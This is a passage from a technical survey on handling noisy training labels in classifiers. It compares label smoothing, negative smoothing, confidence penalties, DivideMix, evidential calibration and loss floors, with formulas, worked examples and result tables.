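| Mislabelled training images, wrong label repeated | 17.88% | 12.27% | 8.32% |
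| All training images, predicted correctly | 77.39% | 80.11% | 81.22% |
| ECE on test images | 0.111 | 0.108 | 0.156 |

Smoothing at a = 0.2 raised the network's accuracy on mislabelled images by 13 points. The share of these images on which it repeated the wrong label fell by 9.6 points, so the rest of the gain came from images it would otherwise have put in a third class.

Lukasik and colleagues did not correct any labels, but the table shows what would have happened if they had replaced every label with the classifier's prediction. Without smoothing, the share of wrong labels would have risen from 20% to 22.6%. With smoothing, it would have stayed about the same at a = 0.1 (19.9%) and fallen slightly at a = 0.2 (18.8%).

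Going from a = 0.1 to a = 0.2 raised the share of mislabelled images predicted correctly by another 4.4 points, but it worsened calibration, increasing the ECE by almost half. Smoothing preserved calibration at a = 0.1 at best, although the paper's summary says it corrects noisy examples "while preserving calibration". According to the caption of the paper's calibration table, smoothing and the loss corrections generally harm calibration. The ECE was measured on test images and the corrections on training images, so the comparison is indirect. Still, an engineer who chose the smoothing rate by ECE would have picked 0.1 and missed the better corrections at 0.2.

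Forward correction also worsened calibration, raising ECE to 0.153 and 0.165 at the two settings, and backward correction raised it to 0.214 and 0.266. But smoothing lowered the network's confidence in both correct and wrong labels, whereas the corrections raised it. Most likely, the unsmoothed network was somewhat overconfident, smoothing with a = 0.1 roughly offset this, and a = 0.2 lowered confidence too much.

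### Why smoothing helps

To explain the gain, Lukasik and colleagues rewrite the smoothed loss as ordinary cross-entropy plus a penalty. For an image with scores z_1 to z_K, the penalty is proportional to

K × log(exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)) − (z_1 + … + z_K)

The smoothing penalty does not depend on the observed label, so it cannot push the network towards a wrong one. It is lowest when all scores are equal and grows as they spread out. With three classes, it is 3.30 for scores of 0, 0 and 0, 4.22 for 2, 1 and 0, and 6.43 for 4, 2 and 0. Lukasik and colleagues proved that in a linear classifier, which computes each score as a weighted sum of the inputs, the penalty alone is lowest when all weights are zero. Smoothing therefore shrinks the weights, much as the common penalty on squared weights does.

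They illustrate the benefit with two clusters of points, one positive and one negative, in which they relabelled 5% of the negative points as positive. The wrong labels pulled a linear classifier's boundary towards the negative cluster. Smoothing and a penalty on squared weights each moved it back towards the correct position.

Shrinking the weights does not always help, however. For a linear classifier with squared loss and centred inputs, smoothing multiplies all weights by 1 − a. This leaves the order of the classes unchanged, so it cannot correct any predictions. The gain must come from cases where the penalty changes the direction of the weights as well as their size. The proof for linear classifiers does not establish that this happens in deep networks.

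Ko, Yi and Yun (2022), in *A Gift from Label Smoothing*, extend the argument to networks whose last layer is linear and fixed. In these networks, the penalty shrinks the features that the earlier layers compute and, under further assumptions, makes them change more slowly as the input changes. Both effects grew with the smoothing rate in a 34-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10. The slower change plausibly makes wrong labels harder to memorise. To memorise one wrong label among many similar images, a network must give that image a very different output from its neighbours, which is difficult if its outputs change slowly.

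### Training a second network on the first one's outputs

In distillation, a "student" network trains on the probabilities that a "teacher" network assigns. When both train on the same images, this in effect replaces every label with a soft pseudo-label, so it closely resembles the correction step.

Müller, Kornblith and Hinton found in 2019 that on clean data, training the teacher on smoothed labels improved the teacher but made the student worse. They argued that a teacher's scores carry information about how classes relate, for example that an image of a cat looks more like a dog than a truck, and that smoothing erases some of this information.

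With 20% label noise, Lukasik and colleagues found that smoothing the teacher's labels instead helped the student. On CIFAR-100, it raised the student's accuracy from 64.0% to 64.5% with 32-layer networks and from 64.3% to 65.6% with 56-layer networks. Apparently the benefit of a teacher that had learned fewer wrong labels outweighed the lost information. But networks trained directly on smoothed labels had gained about four points over those trained on unsmoothed labels, so the student got only a small part of that advantage. Training on a network's soft predictions seems to provide much of the same benefit even without smoothing.

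Forward correction produced even better teachers, whose students reached 66.7% and 66.4%. At the same setting, the 32-layer network had a much higher ECE with forward correction than with smoothing (0.153 against 0.108), so the worse-calibrated teacher produced the better student. Distillation softened all teachers' outputs with a temperature of 2, which may have reduced the effect of overconfidence.

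The paper reports much larger gains on CIFAR-10, of 6.5 and 9.1 points, but they are doubtful. Its accuracies for plain distillation, 80.44% and 77.98%, are identical to those it lists elsewhere for networks trained without distillation. If this is a copying error, most of the apparent gain may come from distillation itself.

### Negative smoothing

If label noise already acts like smoothing, heavy noise may smooth the labels too much. In *To Smooth or Not?*, Wei, Liu and colleagues (2022) therefore allow a negative smoothing rate. With three classes and a rate of −0.3, the label becomes 1.2 for the observed class and −0.1 for each of the others. The entries still sum to 1, but they are no longer probabilities.

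Their formula for the best rate follows from a short calculation with two classes and symmetric noise. Let r* be the rate that would work best on clean labels. A clean label smoothed at r* puts a weight of 1 − r*/2 on the clean class. A noisy label is right with probability 1 − ε, so after smoothing at rate a, the average weight on the clean class is (1 − a)(1 − ε) + a/2. Setting the two equal gives

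a = (r* − 2ε)/(1 − 2ε)

Noise at rate ε has the same average effect as smoothing at rate 2ε. If 2ε is smaller than r*, the labels need more smoothing. If it is larger, some of the smoothing must be undone with a negative rate. With an error rate of 0.3 and r* = 0, the best smoothing rate is −0.6/0.4 = −1.5, which gives the observed class a weight of 1.75 and the other class −0.75. Since 70% of labels are right, the average weight on the clean class is 0.7 × 1.75 − 0.3 × 0.75 = 1, as with clean labels. Under symmetric noise, backward correction is the special case with r* = 0.

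For K classes, the break-even point is r* = Kε/(K − 1). In the running example this is 0.22, so the formula gives a positive smoothing rate only if the best rate for clean labels would be above 0.22.

On AG News, a collection of news items in four topics, the rate predicted by the formula was the best one tested, or within 0.1 points of it, at every noise level up to 40%. With 40% symmetric noise, the formula gives a rate of −1.14. A network trained at that rate reached 86.4% accuracy, compared with 82.4% without smoothing and 79.8% with a rate of 0.4. Training on clean labels gave 88.2%.

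The image results are less tidy. In this table, the best rates are in brackets.

| Dataset and noise | No smoothing | Best positive rate | Best negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20% symmetric | 85.08% | 88.88% (0.8) | 88.94% (−6) |
| CIFAR-10, 60% symmetric | 75.34% | 74.21% (0.4) | 77.42% (−6) |
| CIFAR-10, 20% asymmetric | 88.32% | 90.49% (0.4) | 89.70% (−6) |
| CIFAR-10, 30% asymmetric | 86.27% | 87.90% (0.4) | 88.33% (−0.4) |
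| CIFAR-100, 40% symmetric | 48.03% | 54.26% (0.4) | 58.35% (−4) |
| CIFAR-100, 60% symmetric | 38.11% | 41.57% (0.4) | 46.46% (−6) |

Negative smoothing rates clearly perform best under heavy symmetric noise, as the theory predicts. Positive rates perform best at 20% asymmetric noise, where each corrupted label moves to the next class in a fixed order. Negative smoothing subtracts the same amount from every unobserved class, so it cannot cancel errors that all go to one class.

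However, the formula does not predict the size of the best smoothing rate on images. For CIFAR-100 with 60% noise and r* = 0, it gives −1.54, but accuracy kept rising as the rate was lowered to −6, the lowest tested. The formula also does not easily explain why positive smoothing still gained 3.5 points there. Its derivation relies on averages over many labels for the same input, so memorisation undermines it, just as memorisation undermines forward correction.

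### The role of the warm-up

How well negative smoothing works on these image sets depends on how training begins. Wei and colleagues trained networks either directly or after a warm-up of 120 passes with ordinary cross-entropy, followed by 100 passes at a very low learning rate, and reported the better result for each smoothing rate. On CIFAR-10 with 20% asymmetric noise, a rate of −0.4 gave 19.7% accuracy without the warm-up and 89.6% with it. On CIFAR-100 with 40% noise, a rate of −0.8 gave 22.6% without the warm-up and 57.5% with it.

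With a negative weight, the loss has no lower limit. For two classes with weights of 1.75 and −0.75, the loss is −1.5 when the network gives the observed class 90%, about −5.2 at 99.9%, and keeps falling as the probability approaches 100%. In one of Wei and colleagues' tests on a small dataset, the average loss fell to about −62,000. Xia and colleagues also argue that the loss has no minimum. Using the original code, they could not get training runs stable enough to study negative smoothing.

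The warm-up also makes it harder to compare negative smoothing with unsmoothed training. Wei and colleagues compared direct and warmed-up training but left out a rate of zero, so some of the gain over 38.11% may come from the different schedule. The evidence for an advantage over positive smoothing is stronger. With the same warm-up on CIFAR-100 at 60% noise, a rate of 0.4 gave 41.6% and −6 gave 47.2%.

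With real human errors, it mattered less whether the smoothing rate was positive or negative. On Clothing1M, the best positive rate gave 73.4% and the best negative rate 74.2%. On the crowd-labelled versions of CIFAR-10, the two differed by at most half a point, but on CIFAR-100N negative smoothing led by 2.8 points. More elaborate methods outperform both. On CIFAR-100 with 60% symmetric noise, early-learning regularisation, which keeps the network close to its predictions from early in training, reached 60.5%.

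### Smoothing can spoil the ranking

Xia and colleagues studied how smoothing affects ranking quality in selective classification, where a classifier answers only if its confidence is high enough. They trained a 50-layer ResNet on ImageNet at several smoothing rates and tested it on 40,000 photographs and about 51,000 sketches of the same classes. They counted the errors among the 9,088 most confident predictions, which were the top 10%.

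| Smoothing rate | Errors among photographs | Errors among sketches | Total | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94 | 74 | 168 | 1.8% |
| 0.1 | 174 | 296 | 470 | 5.2% |
| 0.2 | 225 | 549 | 774 | 8.5% |
| 0.3 | 258 | 647 | 905 | 10.0% |

Smoothing improved accuracy over all images, but at a rate of 0.3 it increased errors in the top tenth more than fivefold. Most of the increase came from the sketches, which differ from the training photographs, but errors among photographs also rose. A vision transformer, which has a different design, showed the same pattern, with errors rising from 125 to 548. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, limiting errors to 1% of accepted predictions would have required rejecting nearly all of the smoothed networks' predictions.

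The explanation lies in how smoothing changes each training step. Compared with ordinary training, it pushes the score of a class down by an amount proportional to

a × (true probability of the class − 1/K)

For the network's top prediction, the true probability is the chance that the prediction is right. With ten classes and a = 0.1, the extra push from smoothing is 0.09 downwards if the prediction is certainly right and 0.01 upwards if it is certainly wrong. Among predictions with the same confidence, smoothing therefore holds back the right ones more. This does harm because networks fit some inputs better than others. If a network fitted all inputs perfectly, it would output the smoothed true probabilities, which have the same order as the true ones.

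Xia and colleagues added no label noise. Noise could change the result on training images, because there smoothing's downward push depends on the observed label. When an image is mislabelled, smoothing lowers the network's confidence if it predicts the wrong label, but has little effect if it predicts the clean class. This should help to rank the two kinds of prediction correctly. Lukasik and colleagues' measurements fit this, since on mislabelled images smoothing lowered confidence mostly in the wrong label. On correctly labelled images, which are the majority in most datasets, smoothing lowers confidence in correct predictions, which works against the ranking. Which effect is larger has to be measured on each dataset.

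Wei and colleagues report that negative smoothing makes networks more confident when they are right and less confident when they are wrong. This is not evidence that it improves the ranking, because they define confidence as the probability of the true class minus the average probability of the other classes. By this definition, a network that gives 100% to a wrong class has the lowest possible confidence, yet a selection rule would accept its prediction first.

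### Repairing the ranking after training

Xia and colleagues recommend logit normalisation, an existing method that requires no retraining. It subtracts the average score from each of an image's scores, divides the results by their p-norm and ranks the image by the largest value. The p-norm is the p-th root of the sum of the absolute values, each raised to the power p. The method uses the p that works best on a validation set.

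For example, a network might score two images on four classes, giving image A scores of 3, −1, −1 and −1 and image B scores of 3.73, 0.73, −2.23 and −2.23. Softmax gives the top class about 95% in both cases. With p = 2, the largest normalised score is 0.87 for A and 0.76 for B, so B ranks lower. In smoothed networks, wrong predictions tend to have a higher top score than right ones with the same softmax confidence, so this adjustment moves errors down the ranking. It brought the smoothed networks close to the unsmoothed ones in selection but did little for networks trained without smoothing.

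In label correction, the normalised score can rank examples, but it cannot serve as the weight of a soft pseudo-label because it is not a probability. Choosing p also requires knowing which validation predictions are right, so an engineer with noisy data first needs a small set of reliable labels.

### Rare images

Liu also compared smoothing with loss correction for rare images, assuming two classes and a network that memorises the labels each method effectively gives it. Loss correction moves the label further towards the majority of the observed labels for similar images, whether or not that majority is right, while smoothing moves it towards an even split. Liu proved that smoothing gives a lower error than loss correction when most of the observed labels are wrong, and a higher error when most are right.

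Suppose there are three near-identical images, the error rate is 20% and the smoothing rate is 0.2. If two of the three labels are wrong, loss correction gives the correct class a weight of 0.22 and smoothing gives it 0.37. If only one is wrong, loss correction gives it 0.78 and smoothing gives it 0.63. With a single image and a wrong label, loss correction gives the correct class a weight of 0 and smoothing gives it 0.1.

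Liu calls smoothing a safe choice for rare inputs, but it is safe only in that it limits the damage when most of an input's three labels are wrong. At this error rate, that happens only about 10% of the time, so loss correction is usually better. Smoothing leaves the more probable class unchanged in all these cases. A procedure that replaces labels with the top class therefore gains nothing from it here, while one that uses soft labels or a confidence threshold may avoid some confident mistakes.

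### Smoothing each label by a different amount

Uniform smoothing weakens right and wrong labels alike. Adaptive methods are designed to smooth mostly the doubtful ones. Ko and colleagues set the smoothing rate for each image to 1 minus the network's confidence in the observed label. A label with 95% confidence loses 5% of its weight, and one with 30% loses 70%. Because confidence fluctuates during training, they use its moving average.

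The method applies the smoothing to additional classifiers attached to the network's intermediate layers, since smoothing the main classifier gave lower accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the full method raised accuracy from 87.0% to 92.2% with 20% symmetric noise and from 74.1% to 81.4% with 40% instance-dependent noise. On CIFAR-100 with 50% symmetric noise, it raised accuracy from 42.5% to 59.7%. The method also combines the predictions of several classifiers, so these gains do not come from smoothing alone. Like trust scores based on confidence, the rule stops working once a network has memorised a wrong label, because the smoothing then disappears.

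Other rules can have the opposite effect. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Learning Induces Adaptive Label Smoothing*, describe a 2022 rule that smooths less when a network's output is spread over many classes, which is often when confidence in the observed label is low. They argue that it is hard to choose between such hand-made rules, and propose variational learning instead, which learns a distribution over each network weight rather than a single value. They show that its training steps resemble ordinary steps with slightly altered labels, and that the alterations are larger for ambiguous or unusual inputs.

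On CIFAR-100 with 20% of labels moved to the next class, the variational method beat the best uniform smoothing rate by 9.1 points. It also did better on Clothing1M. On CIFAR-10 with a different label error rate for each class, uniform smoothing stayed near 10% accuracy at the highest noise levels, no better than guessing, while the variational method still learned. The comparison does not isolate the effect of adaptive smoothing, because variational training also added noise to the network's features and used a different learning-rate schedule.

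All these methods depend to some degree on a network that already makes useful predictions. *GCI-ViTAL* (2024) smooths labels according to a vision transformer's attention patterns, and its analysis predicts no gain if the initial model is poor.

### When to smooth before selecting or correcting labels

The right choice depends on which of the network's outputs the later steps use. If they use only its top class, as when they replace all the labels, moderate smoothing is a reasonable default at error rates around 20%. Lukasik and colleagues' results support smoothing rates of 0.1 to 0.2. The number of errors in a small, carefully checked sample is a better guide to the exact smoothing rate than the ECE.

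Smoothing is riskier if the procedure keeps the most confident predictions. An engineer should use the checked sample to compare errors among the top predictions of a smoothed and an unsmoothed network, and try logit normalisation on the smoothed one. It may also be worth training both networks and taking the ranking from the unsmoothed one and the new labels from the smoothed one, though this takes roughly twice the compute.

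A fixed confidence threshold needs adjusting whenever the smoothing rate changes. With ten classes and a smoothing rate of a = 0.2, a network that reproduces its training labels never gives a class a probability above 0.82, so a threshold of 0.9 would reject every prediction. Soft pseudo-labels pass the same lowered probabilities to the next network, and smoothing them again would lower them further.

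Positive smoothing becomes less dependable at error rates of 40% or more. Negative smoothing can then give higher accuracy if the errors are roughly symmetric, but it requires a warm-up and pushes the network towards extreme confidence. Negative smoothing is therefore better suited to a procedure that needs only the predicted class than to one that uses probabilities to decide which labels to trust.

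## Penalising confidence during training

Unlike label smoothing, a confidence penalty leaves the labels alone and adds a charge for confident predictions to the training loss. Pereyra, Tucker and colleagues (2017), in *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions*, tested the usual version, which relies on entropy, a measure of how widely a prediction spreads its probability over the classes:

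H = −(p_1 × log p_1 + … + p_K × log p_K)

loss = −log(probability of the observed label) − b × H

Entropy is 0 when one class has all the probability, and log K when all K classes have equal probability. Subtracting it from the loss penalises low-entropy predictions, and b controls the strength of the penalty.

With ten classes, the loss on a single image is lowest when the confidence p in the observed label satisfies p × log(9p/(1 − p)) = 1/b. This gives p = 99.96% for b = 0.1, 90% for b = 0.25 and 48% for b = 1.

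### How the penalty differs from smoothing

Pereyra and colleagues point out that both methods measure how far a prediction is from an even split over the classes. Both use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions that depends on their order, and they use it in opposite orders. The practical difference is visible in the gradient, which determines how far a training step moves each class's score. As described earlier, smoothing adds a downward push to each score. For class k it is a × (y_k − 1/K), where y_k is 1 for the observed class and 0 for the others. The penalty's extra downward push is

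b × p_k × (log p_k + H)

which depends on the prediction but not on the label, whereas smoothing's depends on the label but not on the prediction. Suppose a network gives an image 97% "cat" and splits the other 3% evenly over nine classes. The table lists the pushes on the score for "cat", with positive numbers raising it.

| Observed label | Cross-entropy alone | Extra from smoothing, a = 0.1 | Extra from penalty, b = 0.25 |
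|---|---|---|---|
| cat | +0.03 | −0.09 | −0.04 |
| dog | −0.97 | +0.01 | −0.04 |

If the label is "cat", both methods reverse the small upward push and lower the network's confidence. If the image is a cat mislabelled "dog", smoothing pushes slightly towards the correct prediction, while the penalty pushes away from it. Both effects are small in that case compared with the push of 0.97 from cross-entropy.

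The penalty also fades as confidence approaches 1. When the network gives "cat" a probability of 99.9% and the label is "cat", the penalty's extra push towards lower confidence is only 0.002, while smoothing's is still 0.09. A penalty added late in training would therefore be slow to lower the confidence of a network that is already very confident.

Pereyra and colleagues compared label smoothing with the confidence penalty on standard image, language and speech tasks. On CIFAR-10 without data augmentation (random changes to the training images), the error was 7.04% with neither method, 6.89% with smoothing and 6.77% with the penalty. With augmentation, the penalty did not reduce the error. In speech recognition, smoothing cut the error by 1.6 points and the penalty cut it by 1.2.

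The experiments measured task performance, not calibration, and used it to choose b, the weight on the confidence penalty. On MNIST's handwritten digits, b = 1 worked best, with an error of 1.17%. A network that exactly minimised the loss with b = 1 would be only 48% confident on a clear training digit, so the weight that gives the best accuracy can make a network severely underconfident.

### DivideMix and the loss mixture

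*DivideMix* (Li, Socher and Hoi, 2020), which later methods still build on, used the penalty for a narrower purpose, to keep the losses of correctly and wrongly labelled images apart. The method relies on this difference in loss, which appears early in training because networks tend to fit correct labels sooner than wrong ones.

After a warm-up of 10 passes over CIFAR-10 or 30 over CIFAR-100, the method computes the loss of every training image and fits two bell curves to the distribution of losses. The low-loss curve represents correct labels and the high-loss curve wrong ones. An image's trust score w is the probability that its loss belongs to the low-loss curve:

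w = (height of the low-loss curve) / (combined height of both curves)

Each height is multiplied by the share of images its curve represents. In the running example, suppose the low-loss curve covers 80% of images, with a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and the high-loss curve covers 20%, with a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.2. An image with a loss of 0.3 then has a trust score of 0.77, and one with a loss of 0.4 scores 0.13.

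DivideMix trains two networks side by side. For images with w of at least 0.5, it blends the observed label with the network's prediction, weighting them by w and 1 − w. For the other images, it replaces the label with the average of the two networks' predictions. Each network uses the other's split of the images into these two groups, to limit confirmation bias.

With asymmetric noise, the wrong labels form a pattern that the network learns quickly during the warm-up, so it becomes confident in right and wrong labels alike and most losses shrink towards zero. Suppose the two curves now have means of 0.02 and 0.05 and standard deviations of 0.03 and 0.05. A typical mislabelled image, with a loss of 0.05, gets a trust score of 0.80, the same as an image picked at random. With the earlier curves, a typical mislabelled image scored almost zero.

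Li and colleagues therefore subtract the entropy from the warm-up loss when the noise is asymmetric. Here b = 1, so with ten classes the cross-entropy of a fully fitted label would settle near 0.74 instead of 0. The penalty keeps the losses from collapsing, but it separates the two groups only if the network has not yet fitted both equally well. The method fits curves to the loss values, so their spread matters as well as their order.

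The direct evidence is a set of loss histograms for CIFAR-10 with 40% asymmetric noise. After ten passes of training, the losses were mostly close to zero with ordinary training but more evenly spread with the penalty. The complete method reached 93.4% accuracy, compared with 85.0% for ordinary training and 89.2% for the best earlier method.

The ablations remove one component at a time, but none isolates the effect of the penalty. At the same noise level, accuracy fell to 87.7% without the blending of labels, 89.5% without augmentation and 91.9% with a single network. Li and colleagues report test accuracy and how well the mixture separates right labels from wrong ones, but no measure of calibration.

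DivideMix also raises confidence at a later step, when it sharpens each blended label or pseudo-label before training on it. Sharpening squares the probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1. Suppose an image labelled "dog" has a trust score of 0.77 and a prediction of 90% "cat" and 10% "dog". The blended label is 79% "dog", and sharpening raises that to 94%. If "dog" is wrong, the network trains on a more confident error. Li and colleagues nevertheless found sharpening essential for good performance.

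### Mixup

DivideMix then applies mixup, which blends pairs of training examples. If x_1 and x_2 are two images with labels y_1 and y_2,

new image = λ × x_1 + (1 − λ) × x_2

new label = λ × y_1 + (1 − λ) × y_2

Mixup draws the weight λ at random for each pair of images. With λ = 0.7, a cat and a dog are superimposed in one picture labelled 70% "cat" and 30% "dog". Like smoothing, mixup makes labels less certain, but it also changes the images, so the softer label describes what is in the picture. A network can still memorise a wrong label, but it has to learn it from many different blends.

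In Li and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10 with 50% symmetric noise, mixup alone raised final accuracy from 57.9% to 77.6%. Accuracy with mixup had peaked at 87.1% earlier in training, so mixup slowed memorisation but didn't prevent it.

### Penalties on pseudo-labels

In self-training, a network learns from its own pseudo-labels, so overconfidence affects the training data more directly. *Confidence Regularized Self-Training* (Zou, Yu and colleagues, 2019) studies self-training in domain adaptation, where a network trained on labelled images of one kind must learn to classify unlabelled images of another. The network predicts labels for the new images, keeps the confident ones and retrains on them, so any confident errors spread.

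*Two-phase Pseudo Label Densification for Self-training based Domain Adaptation* (2020) describes a remedy that adds a third term to the training loss, next to one for the labelled images and one for the pseudo-labelled images. According to the paper, this term prevents overconfident predictions of the pseudo-labels. One version softens the pseudo-labels, and another smooths the network's outputs.

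Penalising the confidence of pseudo-labels always makes them softer than hard labels, but when the penalty's weight α is below 1, they are still more confident than the predictions they came from. The label that minimises cross-entropy minus α times its own entropy is the prediction with every probability raised to the power 1/α and rescaled to sum to 1. With α = 2, a prediction of 90% and 10% becomes 75% and 25%. With α = 0.5, it becomes 99% and 1%, which is the same transformation as DivideMix's sharpening.

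Zou and colleagues report that both versions outperformed the same method without the penalty, in image classification and in segmentation, where a network labels every pixel. *Angular Visual Hardness* (2019) found that combining the two worked best. Because the comparison removes the penalty from the same method, it is better evidence for the penalty than DivideMix provides. But better task performance does not show that the probabilities became more accurate, because softer pseudo-labels can limit the damage from wrong predictions even if calibration stays poor.

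COSINE applies a similar idea to text classifiers trained on labels from hand-written rules. *Customer Sentiment Analysis using Weak Supervision for Customer-Agent Chat* (2021), which used COSINE on customer-service conversations, describes two parts of the method. One gives more weight to examples with higher confidence, and the other smooths the predictions to prevent overconfidence. The weighting makes the smoothing more important, because without smoothing an overconfident wrong pseudo-label would count for more than a less confident correct one.

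### Adding a constant to softmax

Zong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Dirichlet-Based Prediction Calibration for Learning with Noisy Labels*, change how the network turns scores into probabilities. They blame overconfidence on softmax giving the same probabilities when a constant c is added to every score. Adding c multiplies every exponential by exp(c), and this factor cancels when softmax divides by their sum.

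Zong and colleagues give an example with four classes, in which one image has scores of 0, 2, 0 and 0, and another has −2, 0, −2 and −2. Softmax gives the second class 71% in both cases. They argue that the second image should get a lower probability, because the first shows positive evidence for the class while the second only looks less like the alternatives.

Their calibrated softmax adds a constant γ to each exponential:

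p_k = (exp(z_k) + γ) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K) + Kγ)

Zong and colleagues describe γ as a constant "in the exponent term", but it must be outside the exponent, because a constant inside would cancel as before. They set γ to 10/K, which is 2.5 in this example. The probability of the second class falls to 49% for the first image and 31% for the second image.

The formula smooths the prediction instead of the label. If S is the sum of the exponentials, the new probability is a mixture of ordinary softmax, with weight S/(S + 10), and an even split, with weight 10/(S + 10). In the example, the even split gets 49% of the weight for the first image and 88% for the second.

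This smoothing weakens as scores grow. If the top score is 7 and the other three are 0, the even split has less than 1% of the weight and the confidence is still about 99%. A network can therefore return to high confidence by learning larger scores. Softmax ignores a shared constant, but that does not by itself make it overconfident, since it can represent well-calibrated probabilities. Only measurements can show whether the change improves calibration in practice.

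### The evidential loss and the margin

As a side effect, the constant weakens the downward push that cross-entropy gives the scores of classes other than the observed one. In the first image above, if the second class is the observed one, the push on each other class falls from 0.096 to 0.049. Zong and colleagues compensate with an evidential loss, which treats exp(z_k) as the amount of evidence for class k.

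The evidence defines a Dirichlet distribution, which assigns a probability density to every possible list of class probabilities. Its parameter for class k is exp(z_k)/γ + 1. With no evidence, all parameters are 1 and every list is equally plausible. As evidence for one class grows, the distribution concentrates on lists that give that class a high probability. The mean of the distribution equals the output of the calibrated softmax.

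The loss has two terms:

loss = −log(average probability of the observed label) + β × (KL divergence from the no-evidence distribution)

The method sets β to 0.5 and removes the evidence for the observed label before computing the KL divergence. The KL term therefore penalises only evidence for the other classes, which is nearly the opposite of a confidence penalty. If the observed label is wrong, the term also suppresses evidence for the correct class. In the main phase of training, Zong and colleagues apply the loss only to images already selected as correctly labelled, so this happens only when a mislabelled image is selected by mistake.

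To select images, they replace the loss with a margin:

margin = score of the observed class − highest score of any other class

Zong and colleagues fit two bell curves, as in DivideMix, but to the margins instead of the losses, and trust images that belong to the high-margin curve. Margins separate confident predictions more widely than losses do. With two classes, confidences of 99% and 99.9% have losses of 0.010 and 0.001 but margins of 4.6 and 6.9. However, adding a constant to all scores also leaves the margin unchanged. Both images in their example have a margin of 2 for the second class, so the margin cannot distinguish the two cases that motivated the method. Any benefit must come from how training with the new loss changes the network's scores.

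The ablation removes the evidential loss, the margin or a second output layer that keeps training on unlabelled images from blurring the scores. The accuracies are from the end of training under symmetric noise.

| | CIFAR-10, 50% | CIFAR-10, 80% | CIFAR-100, 20% | CIFAR-100, 50% | CIFAR-100, 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 95.2% | 93.5% | 79.4% | 76.5% | 63.0% |
| Without the evidential loss | 94.7% | 93.0% | 78.6% | 75.1% | 60.0% |
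| Without the margin | 94.8% | 93.1% | 77.6% | 76.0% | 57.1% |
| Without the second output layer | 94.9% | 92.5% | 79.6% | 76.1% | 62.4% |

The evidential loss adds 0.5 to 3 points, and the margin matters most on CIFAR-100 with 80% noise. There, combining the evidential loss with selection by loss did worse than leaving it out. Zong and colleagues explain that the KL term fluctuates in this setting and makes the losses unreliable for selection. Adding the evidential loss to another method, UniCon, changed final accuracy by −0.1 to +0.8 points.

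Zong and colleagues measured calibration on CIFAR-10 with 50% symmetric noise. At the end of training, DivideMix's confidence on test images was well above its accuracy, and their method had a much lower ECE. Their method's accuracy was only slightly higher, at 95.2% against 94.4% for DivideMix. The ablation has no ECE figures, so it is unclear which component improved calibration. On the human labels of CIFAR-100N, their method reached 71.4% accuracy, against 71.1% for DivideMix.

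### An evidential method for recognising people

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Calibration to Refinement*, adapt the idea to person re-identification, the task of matching pictures of the same person from different cameras. Datasets typically have fewer than 30 images per person, so discarding doubtful ones leaves even fewer to learn from. Yuan and colleagues replace the fixed γ with learned values linked to the cameras. Their KL term, as they define it, includes the evidence for the observed label, so it penalises confidence in that label too.

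They tested the first stage of their method with and without this term, on data with 20% of the labels wrong. The figures are the share of searches whose top result showed the right person.

| Dataset | Random noise, without the term | With it | Patterned noise, without the term | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market1501 | 85.4% | 87.1% | 82.9% | 83.3% |
| DukeMTMC-ReID | 67.5% | 69.7% | 62.3% | 66.1% |
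| CUHK03 | 19.4% | 25.3% | 23.5% | 27.4% |

Patterned noise mislabels an image as someone who looks similar. The penalty helped in all six comparisons, which makes this the clearest ablation of a confidence penalty among the evidential methods. Yuan and colleagues call this stage "calibration" but evaluate it only by retrieval accuracy.

The gains also may not come from better handling of wrong labels. On CUHK03, the first stage raised the share by 4 points over an earlier method, CORE, when labels were clean, but by only 0.4 points with 20% random noise. On the other two datasets, however, its advantage was largest at 50% noise (4 and 5.4 points).

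### Setting a floor under the loss

A network that has not memorised its labels cannot predict random label errors, so its average loss on a large noisy dataset has a lower limit. Toner and Storkey (2023), in *Label Noise*, use this limit to stop training from fitting the noise. If every image clearly belongs to one class and the noise is symmetric with error rate ε, the limit is

B = −(1 − ε) × log(1 − ε) − ε × log(ε/(K − 1))

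In the running example, B is 0.94, the true answer's loss in the earlier forward-correction example. Memorising the labels pushes the loss below this limit.

Toner and Storkey replace the average loss of each batch of images with its distance from B. Training proceeds as usual when the average loss is above B, but when it is below B, the gradient changes sign and the network partly unlearns what it has fitted. The method needs only an estimate of the error rate, not the whole transition matrix. Some of their accuracies on clean test images follow.

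| Dataset and noise | Cross-entropy | With the floor | Forward correction | With the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20% symmetric | 76.9% | 84.5% | 84.7% | 86.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 40% symmetric | 59.9% | 76.0% | 75.1% | 82.2% |
| CIFAR-100, 40% symmetric | 35.3% | 39.9% | 43.7% | 50.2% |
| CIFAR-100, 40% asymmetric | 42.4% | 34.7% | 41.4% | 43.8% |

Across all experiments, the floor improved accuracy in 82% of cases. The main exceptions occur when the noise is not symmetric, because the formula then sets the floor too high. In the last row, wrong labels stay within groups of five similar classes. If they spread evenly over the other four classes, the true limit is 1.23, but the formula for symmetric noise over 100 classes gives 2.51. Cross-entropy training then stops making progress while the network still has real patterns to learn.

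A floor on the average loss does not guarantee calibrated predictions. In the running example, a network could be 99% confident in every prediction, repeat the wrong label on about a third of the mislabelled images, and still have an average loss of 0.94. Toner and Storkey report only test accuracy, so we cannot tell whether the floor improved the probabilities or only reduced memorisation.

### Methods that gain by raising confidence

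Several methods, including DivideMix's sharpening and negative label smoothing, improve accuracy by encouraging confident predictions instead of penalising them. *Cycle Self-Training for Domain Adaptation* (Liu, Wang and Long, 2021) uses Tsallis entropy, a family of measures that includes ordinary entropy, to favour confident predictions and improve pseudo-labels.

One reason raising confidence can help is that a network learns nothing from its own soft predictions for the same images. The prediction already equals the label, so the gradient is zero. Sharpening an 80% "cat" prediction into a hard label creates an upward push of 0.2 on the "cat" score. *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2020) makes this argument for data that change gradually over time. Its theory requires both sharpened labels and regularisation, meaning limits on how the network can fit them. In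 its experiments, regularisation remained important even with more data.

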